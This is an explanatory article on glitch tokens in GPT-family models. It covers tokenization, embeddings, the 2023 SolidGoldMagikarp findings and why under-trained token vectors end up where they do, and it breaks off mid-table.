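# Glitch tokens and what they show about the minds of language models

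## Tokens, vocabularies and embeddings

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that makes the model behave abnormally when it appears in a prompt. The best-known example dates from early 2023, when OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT answered a request to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp" with the word "distribute". Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), who investigated the failure, got the same answer reliably over many attempts. They also found that ChatGPT replaced other strings, such as " TheNitromeFan", which it repeated as "182". Futurism's *Forbidden Phrases* reports that when the chatbot was given " SolidGoldMagikarp", it explained the meaning of "disperse".

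What does such a mistake show about how language models think? Some of these strings also drew refusals and insults, so does it show anything about what the models want? The answers depend on how a model turns the user's text into a reply, and the first step is to cut that text into pieces.

### From text to token numbers

A language model does arithmetic, so a program called the tokenizer first turns text into numbers. It cuts the text into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed list, called the vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in the list. A token may be a word, part of a word, a symbol or a single byte (the small unit in which computers store text). In the vocabulary of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, " SolidGoldMagikarp" has the number 43,453 in a list of 50,257. The model receives that one number instead of the seventeen letters.

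Most developers build the list by byte-pair encoding, which began as a way of compressing files. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to split words into smaller pieces. Translation systems of the time typically worked from lists of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and had trouble with any word outside the list. The adapted method starts instead with a list of single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, adds that symbol to the list and counts again. The designer chooses only the number of merges, and the size of the final vocabulary is the number of starting characters plus the number of merges.

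Suppose a tiny invented sample contains " hat" five times, " at" four times and " hen" twice. The starting symbols are the space (written ␣ below) and the letters a, e, h, n and t. The most frequent adjacent pair is "a" and "t", which occurs nine times, once in every " hat" and " at". The space and "h" come next with seven.

| Merge | Pair joined | Count | The three words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
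| 1 | a + t | 9 | ␣·h·at, ␣·at, ␣·h·e·n |
| 2 | ␣ + h | 7 | ␣h·at, ␣·at, ␣h·e·n |
| 3 | ␣h + at | 5 | ␣hat, ␣·at, ␣h·e·n |
| 4 | ␣ + at | 4 | ␣hat, ␣at, ␣h·e·n |

The vocabulary now has ten entries, and the sample has shrunk from 40 symbols to 15 tokens. The tokenizer can also encode words from outside the sample, as long as their letters are in the vocabulary. It splits " heat" into " h", "e" and "at" by applying the same merges in the same order.

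The space in front of a word is part of the token. In the toy vocabulary, " hat" is one token, but "hat" at the start of a text, with no space before it, becomes two tokens, "h" and "at". This is why careful writers put the space inside the quotation marks in " SolidGoldMagikarp". Without the space, the GPT-2 tokenizer splits the name into other tokens, and the prompt no longer contains token 43,453.

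Byte-pair encoding never deletes an entry, so merging can also leave pieces in the vocabulary that no longer appear on their own. The piece "at" entered the list with a count of nine, but after the fourth merge every "at" in the sample is part of a longer piece. Sennrich and colleagues noticed the same thing in their own data with the fragment "safeguar", which had been merged into "safeguard" everywhere it occurred. GPT-2's vocabulary has " TheNitrome" at number 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" at 42,090.

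The tokenizer settles how the data will appear before the model sees any of it, as Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. Developers usually derive the merges from a smaller dataset that ideally resembles the training data, according to Land and Bartolo (2024) in *Fishing for Magikarp*, but the two may differ. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the sample for GPT-2's vocabulary included Reddit threads, logs from gaming platforms and the back ends of online shops, and that OpenAI then trained its models on more heavily curated text.

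Developers also reuse vocabularies. GPT-3, the larger model that OpenAI released in 2020, uses GPT-2's vocabulary. So do GPT-J and Phi-2, which other organisations trained on their own datasets. A string can therefore be common enough in the text used to build a vocabulary to get its own token, but almost absent from the text used to train a model, so the model is hardly trained on that token.

### From token numbers to the next word

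The model maps each token number to a vector, a list of numbers called the token's embedding. The embeddings form a table with one row per token. In the smallest GPT-2, each row holds 768 numbers, and the whole table has about 38.6 million adjustable values. These values start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until tokens with related uses tend to have embeddings near one another.

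The embeddings of the prompt then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer alters the vector at every position, partly by mixing in information from earlier positions. The model predicts the next token from the vector that the last layer produces at the prompt's final position.

To make that prediction the model needs a second set of vectors, again one per token, called the unembeddings. It multiplies the final vector with a token's unembedding, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The sum is the token's logit, a raw score. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. In symbols, with z for a logit and T for a setting called temperature,

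p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

For example, in a model with three tokens and vectors of two numbers, the prompt " hat" might have the embedding (0.5, −1), which the layers turn into the final vector (2, 1). The logit of " hat" is then 2×1 + 1×0 = 2, and the model calculates the other two logits the same way.

| Token | Unembedding | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
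|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " hat" | (1, 0) | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| " at" | (0, 1) | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| " hen" | (1, −2) | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

The program that runs the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it out. T cannot be exactly zero in the formula, so by convention "temperature 0" means always taking the token with the highest logit. The same prompt should then produce the same text every time, which makes this setting well suited to experiments.

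A model can thus fail to repeat a word in two ways. The layers may be unable to identify the token from its embedding, or the unembedding may not give that token the highest logit.

### Tied and untied embeddings

A model can use a single table for both sets of vectors, a design called tied embeddings. Press and Wolf (2016) recommended it in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*. In one of their tests, on a large network of an older type than today's models, tying cut the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) from 66 million to 51 million and improved predictions on text outside the training set.

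The saving matters most in small models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, calculate that the two tables make up over 73% of the parameters in the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open research models, and about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version. Roughly in line with this, GPT-2 and the Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters tie their embeddings, while the Qwen3 models from 8 billion upwards do not. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that tying is still standard in many small and medium models, but that several of the largest open models, such as DeepSeek-V3, have dropped it.

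The design matters for glitch tokens because training updates the two tables differently. Press and Wolf found that each training step changes only the current input word's row in the input table, but changes every row in the output table, because every token in the vocabulary receives a score that is too high or too low. If a token never occurs in the training text, its input row is therefore never updated, while its output row is adjusted at every step to lower the token's score.

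With tied embeddings, a token's single vector is trained for both input and output, and the output role shapes it more. Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied and an untied version of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They fitted a linear map to align the embedding tables, then measured similarity on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The tied table scored 0.719 against the untied model's output table and 0.525 against its input table. The two versions had somewhat different training data, which may have affected the scores, but a second pair of models gave the same ordering. In untied models, a token's input and output vectors have little in common, and *Representational Capacity* (2026) found them largely at right angles to each other.

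An explanation that fits GPT-2 may not apply to an untied model such as GPT-J. Outside researchers can't inspect GPT-3 to see whether it is untied, because OpenAI never released its weights. A commenter under Rumbelow and Watkins's post said they believed it was.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Training on next-token prediction alone produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a request, it may answer, or it may write more requests if such a page usually would. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that does what users ask.

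To make InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores outputs by how much people would like them. OpenAI then trained the language model further to produce outputs with high scores. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The training did not change the architecture or the vocabulary, so any faults in the vocabulary remained.

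Some evidence suggests that the odd answers also survive tuning. A contributor to a Twitter thread, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens* (2023), reported asking several OpenAI models to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". The base model code-davinci-002 often produced both "distribute" and "disperse". Of the tuned models, text-davinci-002 reliably gave "disperse", while text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT gave "distribute". Instruction-tuned models from outside this GPT-3.5 family behaved quite differently. The report gives no counts, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that the wrong word came from the base model and that tuning mostly determined which of two near-synonyms appeared. This is relevant to the question of what models want, because tuning is when developers reward some answers over others.

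### Glitch tokens and under-trained tokens

Writers define "glitch token" either by the effect of such tokens or by their cause. The LessWrong wiki entry *Glitch Tokens*, by Raemon and CronoDAS, applies the term to tokens that produce anomalous output. Land and Bartolo's abstract applies it to tokens that are in the vocabulary but nearly or entirely missing from the model's training. In their own analysis, they prefer "under-trained" and reserve "untrained" for tokens that clearly never occurred in the training data.

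A glitch token is one that makes a model behave anomalously. An under-trained token is one that appeared so rarely in training that its occurrences hardly shaped its vectors. Under-training is the leading explanation for glitch tokens, and a definition that merged the two terms would make that explanation true by definition.

Whether a string is a glitch token depends on the model as well as on the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo tested suspect tokens with repetitive prompts that make an ordinary token very likely to come next, and counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% in all of them. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, although all three models share one vocabulary. A token can also look under-trained without misbehaving. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, only 67 of the 999 tokens whose vectors looked least trained were confirmed.

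## The 2023 discovery of strings that GPT-3 could not repeat

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found these tokens by accident in January 2023, when both were on SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Watkins (2024) recalls in *′ petertodd’’s last stand* that Rumbelow had asked him to help her group the GPT models' tokens by their embeddings. They worked with the 50,257 embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, which share GPT-3's vocabulary.

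Rumbelow and Watkins grouped the tokens using k-means, a method that places a chosen number of points among the embeddings, assigns each token to the nearest point, moves each point to the average position of its tokens, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Many of the groups held words with related meanings. To see what a group had in common, they looked up the token nearest to its centre, where one would expect a typical member. In run after run, they instead got the same few strings, such as " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". These strings had no visible connection with the group's meaning and rarely belonged to the group.

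They found little about the strings in a web search, so they asked ChatGPT, which replaced " SolidGoldMagikarp" with "distribute" in its reply. They described the discovery on 5 February 2023 in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, a post on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read. A technical follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, appeared the next day.

Other people had already seen parts of this. In December 2021, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described exploring the weights of the smallest GPT-2, where certain odd tokens kept turning up as outliers. One was "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", which Rumbelow and Watkins later found as well. The researcher also gave this string to the base version of GPT-3 as a prompt, and it produced plausible product data like that on a bridal shop's web pages. The output didn't look faulty, because the researcher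 hadn't asked the model to repeat the string. By 2 February 2023, a few days before the first LessWrong post, a Twitter user had invited others to try that with " SolidGoldMagikarp". Rumbelow and Watkins added a search through the whole vocabulary and a record of what the models wrote.

### The search through the vocabulary

ChatGPT was poorly suited to the search because users could not set its temperature and OpenAI kept changing the model. Rumbelow and Watkins therefore switched to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and ran it at temperature 0.

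They wrote twelve prompt templates that ask the model to repeat a string. The templates combine six wordings, such as "Please repeat back the string" and "Could you please repeat back the string", with single or double quotation marks. Watkins noticed early on that even a small change in the wording or quotation marks could lead to a completely different reply.

For the search, the researchers put each of the 50,257 tokens into a prompt of this type and used a program to compare the reply with the token. The comparison ignored quotation marks and capitalization, and a token also passed if the model spelled it out with hyphens between the letters. All but a few thousand tokens passed. The researchers gave the rest to ChatGPT in lists of 50, asked it to copy each list as accurately as possible, and crossed off every token that it copied correctly, which left 374.

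They then classed about 133 of the 374 tokens as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". Most of the merely confused tokens are fragments of familiar words that seldom stand alone. When asked to repeat "bsite", ChatGPT wrote "website", and it turned "ignty" into "sovereignty" and "ysics" into "physics". These errors are easy to understand, since the model had evidently learned which word each fragment belongs to and completed that word. Rumbelow and Watkins could easily get ChatGPT to write a fragment as part of something longer, but had trouble getting it to write the fragment by itself.

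With a truly weird token, ChatGPT stalled or wrote something unrelated, or davinci-instruct-beta produced something "insulting, sinister or bizarre". So the tone of a reply could decide which group a token went into. Rumbelow and Watkins called their working definition "somewhat fuzzy", and the published lists reflect this. The list of weird tokens soon grew from 133 to 141, and two of its entries, "aterasu" and " Leilan", are also on the list of merely confused ones.

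By the original count, about one token in 380 was truly weird. The true share may well be higher, because the search dropped any token that davinci-instruct-beta failed on but ChatGPT did not, and missed any token that davinci-instruct-beta happened to repeat correctly in a single prompt.

### What the models wrote

In the first post, Rumbelow and Watkins sort davinci-instruct-beta's replies into types. The table gives one example of each main type and, where they name it, the string that produced the reply.

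| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Evasion | "I can't hear you." |
| A different word | "dog", for " DevOnline" |
| Another anomalous token | "SpaceEngineers", for "EStreamFrame" |
| Insult | "You're a jerk.", for "StreamerBot" |
| Ominous humour | "They're not going to be happy about this.", for " externalTo" |
| False spelling | "S-I-N-G-U-R-I-D", for "SpaceEngineers" |
| Appeal to security | "You are not authorized to access this information." |

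Some of the wrong words resembled the original string. The string " Skydragon" sometimes produced "Dragons", and "InstoreAndOnline" produced "Institute" and "Instruction", which begin with the same four letters. The model had therefore learned a little about the meaning or spelling of at least some of these tokens.

Rumbelow and Watkins interpreted the appeals to security as evasion, as though the model were claiming that the user lacked clearance. The model may instead have been reproducing stock sentences that appeared many times in the web pages it was trained on. Other replies of the same kind were stock sentences, such as "You are not allowed to post comments" and the opening of the standard announcement for a test of the American emergency broadcast system.

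The replies that contained another anomalous token raise a question about the word "unspeakable", which Rumbelow and Watkins used for these strings at first. Asked for a Japanese string that means "dragon caller", the model could write " Dragonbound", another string on their list. Asked for " Dragonbound", it wrote "Deity". It was thus able to produce the text " Dragonbound", though not when a prompt asked for it. (A model can also build such a text out of smaller tokens, so this does not prove that it produced the token itself.)

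Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15% of many thousands of GPT-3 completions contained the string " newcom", as in "You said ' newcom'" or "You are a newcommer". This is an ordinary token, presumably from "newcomer", and the GPT models repeated it without trouble. The fragments "slaught", "senal" and "volunte" also recurred, though much less often. A commenter suggested that they came from software that strips the endings off words, which is sometimes used to prepare text for search. Another replied that the puzzle was why GPT-3 wrote the fragments when asked for something else, not how they became tokens. GPT-2 and GPT-J did not write them when Rumbelow and Watkins gave them the same prompts, so the cause was probably specific to GPT-3.

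The older models GPT-2 and GPT-J, which had no training in following instructions, gave blander evasions with many apologies. But GPT-2 XL occasionally produced grandiose lines such as "I am the one who is the most powerful among the demons", and others in which the speaker was unsure whether the user was a human or a Pokémon.

Many prompts also gave different replies on different runs, even at temperature 0. The string " guiActiveUn" led to "You are not a robot" about half the time and "You are a banana" the other half. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that tiny rounding errors were determining which reply the model gave when it scored several almost equally.

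### How far the catalogue is typical

Rumbelow and Watkins were collecting examples of a strange new fault, and they selected the most striking ones for their catalogue. Testing 133 tokens with twelve templates takes at least 1,596 prompts, and they ran many of these repeatedly. The first post shows only several dozen of the replies. Apart from the estimate for " newcom", neither post gives the frequency of any kind of reply, so readers can't tell from the posts alone how common insults were, though the second post links to full results for the first 73 tokens.

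When asked to repeat most of the weird tokens, ChatGPT wrote an opening quotation mark and then stopped. The famous cases where it substituted a different string also changed over time. It first repeated " Smartstocks" as "Followers", then two weeks later as "406", and by the time of the first post it stalled on this string too.

The replies also depended heavily on the wording of the request. Davinci-instruct-beta gave a consistent reply across all twelve templates for only two tokens. It answered " Dragonbound" with "Deity", and it cut the other string short. The most quoted reply, a hyphenated outburst about madness in answer to " petertodd", came from a prompt outside the twelve, to which Watkins had added the word "immediately". Another forum user tested the tokens in GPT-3 without quotation marks, writing each one five times in a row. "ForgeModLoader" then behaved normally, and became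 anomalous only when quotation marks surrounded it.

Some of the dramatic responses came from the wording of the prompts. A commenter under Rumbelow and Watkins's second post told a GPT-3 model that a list of the tokens was a coded language that something had invented to express its internal state and objectives. He asked for a sentence in this language that showed how its inventor might describe itself. The model wrote that it was a powerful being that could distribute its code across the universe. Another reader proposed a control, so the commenter tried the same prompt without the tokens. The model wrote, "I am a sentient being, striving to reach my highest potential". He called this a significant update towards pareidolia, the tendency to see meaningful patterns where there are none.

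This control is a good reason to distrust results from leading prompts, many of which soon followed. It does not discredit the original catalogue, because "Please repeat the string" suggests neither beings nor insults.

### Attempts to reproduce the results

One commenter who tried to get the same results reproduced the wrong words and the replies that broke off after a quotation mark, but not the insults, religious themes, appeals to security or ominous humour. He also got replies that at first looked like evasions. When he asked ChatGPT what one of the Japanese strings was, it replied with a request for more context. He then told it to repeat his original question, and it wrote "What is?". ChatGPT had responded as if the string were missing from the prompt, so a request for more context was a sensible reply.

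His failure to get insults is weaker evidence than it seems. His examples come from ChatGPT, and he asked whether Rumbelow and Watkins had used ChatGPT or GPT-3. Their insults came from davinci-instruct-beta. In early 2023, a request to repeat "?????-?????-" produced "You're a fucking idiot" from that model every time, according to Watkins, and the AI safety communicator Robert Miles demonstrated it in a popular YouTube video. Watkins was later glad of this recording, because at least one person online had suggested that he and Rumbelow had made up their findings.

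By the end of 2023, the same request gave the insult in only about 3% of runs. In the other 97%, the model repeated the string correctly, which Watkins had earlier thought it could not do. He suspected that OpenAI had trained the model a little further during the year, though probably not because of these tokens. The scores for another of his prompts suggested that the model's parameters had changed only slightly. If he is right, the insult and the correct answer had been close in probability all along, and "could not repeat" was too strong for at least this string. OpenAI retired the GPT-3 models in January 2024, so outside researchers can no longer run the original tests.

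### The change to ChatGPT in February 2023

Within days of the first post, ChatGPT could repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" without difficulty. On 14 February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins added a note saying that ChatGPT appeared to have been "patched", although davinci-instruct-beta still gave the strange replies.

Watkins has come to doubt that OpenAI was responding to the publicity, although the timing suggested it. He now thinks it likely that, on or about that day, OpenAI moved ChatGPT to a model with a different vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. The new tokenizer would split " SolidGoldMagikarp" into several ordinary pieces, so the fault would disappear without anyone trying to fix it. This is an inference from ChatGPT's behaviour, but it explains the change at least as well as a patch does.

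A glitch token can also survive a change of vocabulary. In *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string “ davidjl”*, Willison (2023) noted in June that GPT-4 read this string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The string was on Rumbelow and Watkins's original list, and it still had its own token. This suggests that OpenAI was not working through the published list string by string, since it would presumably have fixed this one in its newer model too.

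### Reception

The first post became one of the most popular in LessWrong's history. The forum's moderators promoted it, and one commenter, puzzled by its success, counted it as the tenth highest-rated post of all time. Another reader praised the method more than the result, though he stressed that he had not checked the work in detail. Rumbelow and Watkins had used technical tools to find something odd inside a model, connected it to odd outward behaviour, and then tried to break the model further. The reader wanted many more people to do the same. Another commenter wondered whether researchers should keep such faults private until a company declared its model safe, since the company could repair any published faults before then.

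Others soon found a use for the tokens. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* describes how to use them to identify the base model behind a tuned OpenAI model. The method worked because a tuned model shares oddities with its base model, as the reports of "distribute" and "disperse" had suggested, and because those oddities were not just random noise.

*SolidGoldMagikarp III*, the third post in the series, lists "glitch", "aberrant", "forbidden", "unspeakable" and "cursed" as names then in use for the tokens. Several of these imply that the model is keeping a secret or obeying a ban. One of the discoverers wrote in the comments that it was hard not to study the phenomenon as psychology, because the tokens seemed to be "triggering" GPT-3 and parts of its behaviour felt familiar from dealing with evasive or aggressive people.

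One commenter didn't understand the excitement about the discovery and suspected that the causes were uninteresting and perhaps already well understood. He passed on a colleague's suggestion that it was a case of hubness, a known effect in data with many dimensions, where a few points are the nearest neighbours of a great many others. According to the colleague, hubness also explained why a music retrieval system had kept returning Joni Mitchell's "Don Juan's Reckless Daughter", which its researchers had struggled to understand.

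Hubness is a reasonable explanation for why Rumbelow and Watkins found the same strings nearest to the centres of many unrelated groups. It is a much weaker explanation for why GPT-3 could not repeat those strings, because being close to many other points does not by itself stop a model from copying a word, and ordinary tokens can be hubs too.

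## Why some tokens are never trained, and where their vectors end up

Hubness also doesn't explain why the vectors of " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" in particular were in the middle of the embeddings. That depends on how these strings got into the vocabulary, how often they appeared in the training data, and what training does to the vectors of a token that never appears there.

### Where the strings came from

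*SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces most of the strings to a few online sources. The most famous are usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per comment. SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, RandomRedditorWithNo, Adinida, Smartstocks and davidjl123 all appeared in the forum's "Hall of Counters", a chart of its most active members. According to Willison, davidjl123 leads the chart with 163,477 posts. If OpenAI's sample included Reddit pages that print the author's name beside each comment, these names would have occurred often enough for byte-pair encoding to merge each into a single token.

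Other strings, such as "isSpecialOrderable", "quickShip" and "inventoryQuantity", are field names from the software behind online shops. All three appear in the source code of a page that was apparently selling a dress. Computer games supplied many more. "ForgeModLoader" appears in logs from Minecraft, "PsyNetMessage" appears in logs from Rocket League, and ten of the tokens come from the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program. The names " Leilan", " Mechdragon" and " Skydragon" belong to characters in the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. Three nested tokens from the Japanese for "thirty-one" also seem to come from that game, which once had a dungeon sponsored by Baskin-Robbins, an ice cream chain that advertises 31 flavours.

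Text from a single website, or even a single document, can create a token. GPT-2's vocabulary has tokens for the garbled characters "ÃÂ" repeated 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times, because byte-pair encoding can join two copies of a piece into one twice as long. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, a LessWrong post from September 2024, reports that the 32-repeat version occurs 9,468 times in a recreation of GPT-2's training data, always in text from archive.org.

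OpenAI did not publish the text sample used to build GPT-2's vocabulary, so the sources of its under-trained tokens have to be inferred. The makers of StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, did publish theirs, so Land and Bartolo could look up the sources directly. One document, which demonstrated how long a variable name can be in Java, had produced several long under-trained tokens. A list of solutions to a Wordle game had produced several others, including the Swiss German word "Ostschwizertütsch". Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much any one document can add to the count of a pair.

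### Pieces that a longer token replaces

Other tokens go unused because the tokenizer merges them into a longer token, as it merges "safeguar" into "safeguard". "GoldMagikarp", number 42,202 in GPT-2's vocabulary, lost most of its uses to " SolidGoldMagikarp" in this way. Its one remaining use is in "u/SolidGoldMagikarp", Reddit's way of writing a username, where no space precedes the name and the tokenizer therefore splits it into "Solid" and "GoldMagikarp".

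Byte-pair encoding adds the most frequent pairs first, so a token's number reflects how frequent its pair was. "oreAndOnline", "InstoreAndOnline" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" have the consecutive numbers 40,240 to 40,242. This is consistent with the shorter pieces almost never occurring outside the longest one, since all three merges would then have nearly the same count. "oreAnd" came slightly earlier, at 40,219, and also occurs in programming terms such as "IgnoreAndReturn".

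The gap of 1,251 places between the two Magikarp tokens is larger. A simple explanation is that the name with a space before it was rarer than the name overall, so it was merged later. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* suggests instead that the tokenizer saw more of this user's posts later on, but byte-pair encoding counts the whole sample before every merge.

Ordinary words also produce such fragments. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* predicted that the token " practition" would "probably remain a mystery", but *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* explained it. " practitioner" and " practitioners" have their own tokens, so " practition" is used only for misspellings, words broken across lines and rare forms such as "practitioning". The vocabularies of GPT-4 and GPT-4o contain the same fragment, so it can't be peculiar to GPT-2's data.

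Some tokens could never have been used. Many vocabularies contain an entry for every possible byte, but Land and Bartolo point out that UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, never uses the bytes from F5 to FF (in base-16 notation).

### Did filtering remove the strings from the training text?

Rumbelow and Watkins suspect that OpenAI trained the model on more heavily curated text than it used to build the vocabulary, which fits the case of the usernames well. A comment that is only a number teaches a model very little, so anyone cleaning up a dataset might remove it. The usernames would then still have tokens, but the text they appeared with would be missing from the training data.

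*A New Class of Glitch Tokens* says this is unlikely for most glitch tokens, but defers the argument to a later post. The next day's post, *Glitch Token Catalog*, contains the most useful evidence on the question. It counts how many of the 20,610 files in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, contain each token.

| Token | Probable source | Files that contain it |
|---|---|---|
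| " SolidGoldMagikarp" | r/counting | 0 |
| " TheNitromeFan" | r/counting | 0 |
| "EStreamFrame" | a programming library for the Steam game store | 0 |
| "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" | shop software | 1 |
| " practition" | fragment of "practitioner" | 13 |
| " petertodd" | username of a Bitcoin developer | 29 |
| " practitioner" | ordinary word | 9,942 |
| ".[" | references and code | 20,604 |

The counts for the strings in the first four rows support the idea that the two bodies of text differed. If the training text resembled the sample, a string frequent enough to get a token should occur in more than one of the 20,610 files. But the counts do not show that anyone removed the strings. OpenAI may have taken the two bodies of text from different places, and OpenWebText only imitates GPT-2's training text. Merging alone explains the low count for " practition".

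Land and Bartolo's tests of two open models give some idea of how much each cause contributes. GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, was trained on the same dataset used to build its vocabulary. Of its 993 most suspicious tokens, Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 as under-trained. OLMo v1.7 uses essentially the same vocabulary but was trained on a different dataset, and there they confirmed 178 of 993. The under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX include "FFIRMED", " taxp" and " affidav", which look like leftovers of "AFFIRMED", "taxpayer" and "affidavit". Merging thus seems to produce a few under-trained tokens even when the datasets match, and a mismatch seems to produce many more. The two models also differ in other ways, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

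In the last row of the table, neither cause applies.

 

The token ".[" is on the list of glitch tokens although it occurs in almost every file. *Glitch Token Catalog* proposes that a model learns to mostly ignore tokens that are uninformative in their context. For example, a Japanese word in the middle of an English sentence rarely helps to predict the next English word. The author had not yet measured this inside a model. It is a plausible explanation for common tokens that behave oddly, but a model can't learn to ignore a token that never appears in its training data. If it ignores " SolidGoldMagikarp", the cause must be the vector that the token happens to have.

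### An unused embedding stays where it is or shrinks

At each position in the training text, the model gives every token a probability. The training program then calculates a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. It also calculates a gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise as each parameter rose. The program then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, written η, sets the size of the step.

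The embedding of a token that is absent from the text has no effect on the loss, so its gradient is zero. One common part of training can still alter the row. Many developers use weight decay, which keeps parameters small by multiplying them at every step by a number slightly below 1. For an unused embedding e, and with λ for the strength of the decay, the whole update is

e ← (1 − ηλ) e.

Suppose an unused token starts with the embedding (0.5, −1), the learning rate is 0.0001 and the weight decay is 0.1. Each step multiplies the embedding by 0.99999. After 100,000 steps it has shrunk to about (0.18, −0.37), and after 300,000 steps to about (0.02, −0.05). Without weight decay, it would stay at (0.5, −1).

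Two versions of OLMo behave as this predicts. Land and Bartolo found that the embeddings of unused tokens were near zero in version 1.7, which applies weight decay to the embeddings, but not in version 1, which had no weight decay. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, these embeddings are small but not close to zero, because the training program applies the decay only to weights used in the current calculation.

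These details matter when people try to infer a model's training history from its weights. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* uses embedding lengths as evidence about the text used to train an OpenAI model with public weights. A commenter objected that short embeddings identify unused tokens only if OpenAI applied weight decay to them and did not tie the input and output embedding tables.

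### An unused unembedding moves away from the average final vector

On the output side, the logit of token i is zᵢ = wᵢ · h, where wᵢ is its unembedding and h is the final vector. With softmax written out, the loss is

L = −z(next token) + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

If zᵢ rises slightly, the second term rises at the rate pᵢ, the token's current probability. The first term falls at the rate 1 if i is the token that comes next, and otherwise does not change. The gradient for the logit is therefore pᵢ − yᵢ, where y is 1 for the next token and 0 for all others. Because the logit depends on wᵢ through h, the gradient for the row is (pᵢ − yᵢ)h, and the update is

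wᵢ ← wᵢ − η(pᵢ − yᵢ)h.

For example, the three-token model from the first section had a final vector of (2, 1) and gave " hat" a probability of 66.5%, " at" 24.5% and " hen" 9.0%. Suppose the next token in the text is " at" and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Token | p − y | Old unembedding | New unembedding | Old logit | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " hat" | 0.665 | (1, 0) | (0.867, −0.067) | 2 | 1.67 |
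| " at" | −0.755 | (0, 1) | (0.151, 1.076) | 1 | 1.38 |
| " hen" | 0.090 | (1, −2) | (0.982, −2.009) | 0 | −0.05 |

The correct token's row moves towards the final vector, h, and the other two rows move away from it. An ordinary token's row moves both ways during training, because the token is sometimes correct. For a token that never occurs in the text, y is always 0, so every update moves its row away from h.

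The final vectors do not point evenly in all directions, so these pushes do not fully cancel over many positions, and the part the vectors have in common adds up. Suppose the final vectors alternate between (2, 1) and (2, −1), and an unused token gets a probability of 1% each time. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first position moves the token's row by (−0.002, −0.001) and the second by (−0.002, +0.001). The second entries cancel, so each pair of positions shifts the row by (−0.004, 0), directly away from the average final vector (2, 0).

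Every unused token gets nearly the same training updates, whatever its string. Land and Bartolo therefore expect the unembeddings of these tokens to end up pointing in a similar direction, and they use that direction to search for more of them. They call this expectation a working hypothesis about training, and note that a shared direction would give the model a reliable way to assign very low logits to tokens that are never correct.

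The size of the movement is harder to predict than its direction. The push contains the factor p, so it weakens as the token's probability falls. But most developers use an optimiser such as Adam, which divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so a weak but steady push can still move a row a long way. Some models, including GPT-J, also add a separate number, called a bias, to each token's logit. The gradient for the bias is p − y, so training can lower an unused token's score through the bias instead of through its unembedding.

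### What changes when the two vectors are the same

With tied embeddings, an unused token has the same row for input and output, so the push against h also moves its input vector. In the example with alternating final vectors, suppose the row starts at (0.5, −1), there is no weight decay, and, for simplicity, the token's probability stays at 1%. After 200 pairs of positions, the row has moved by (−0.8, 0).

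| Design | Vector for reading the token | Vector for scoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Untied | (0.5, −1) | (−0.3, −1) |
| Tied | (−0.3, −1) | (−0.3, −1) |

In an untied model, the input vector for an unused token is therefore still random or has shrunk towards zero. In a tied model, training has shaped this vector, but only to stop the model from outputting the token.

### The published distances

Rumbelow and Watkins published the distances of many tokens from the centroid, the average of all the embeddings, for three models with the same vocabulary. These distances offer a way to check the derivation.

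| Model | Embeddings | Anomalous token | Its distance | Mean distance of all tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
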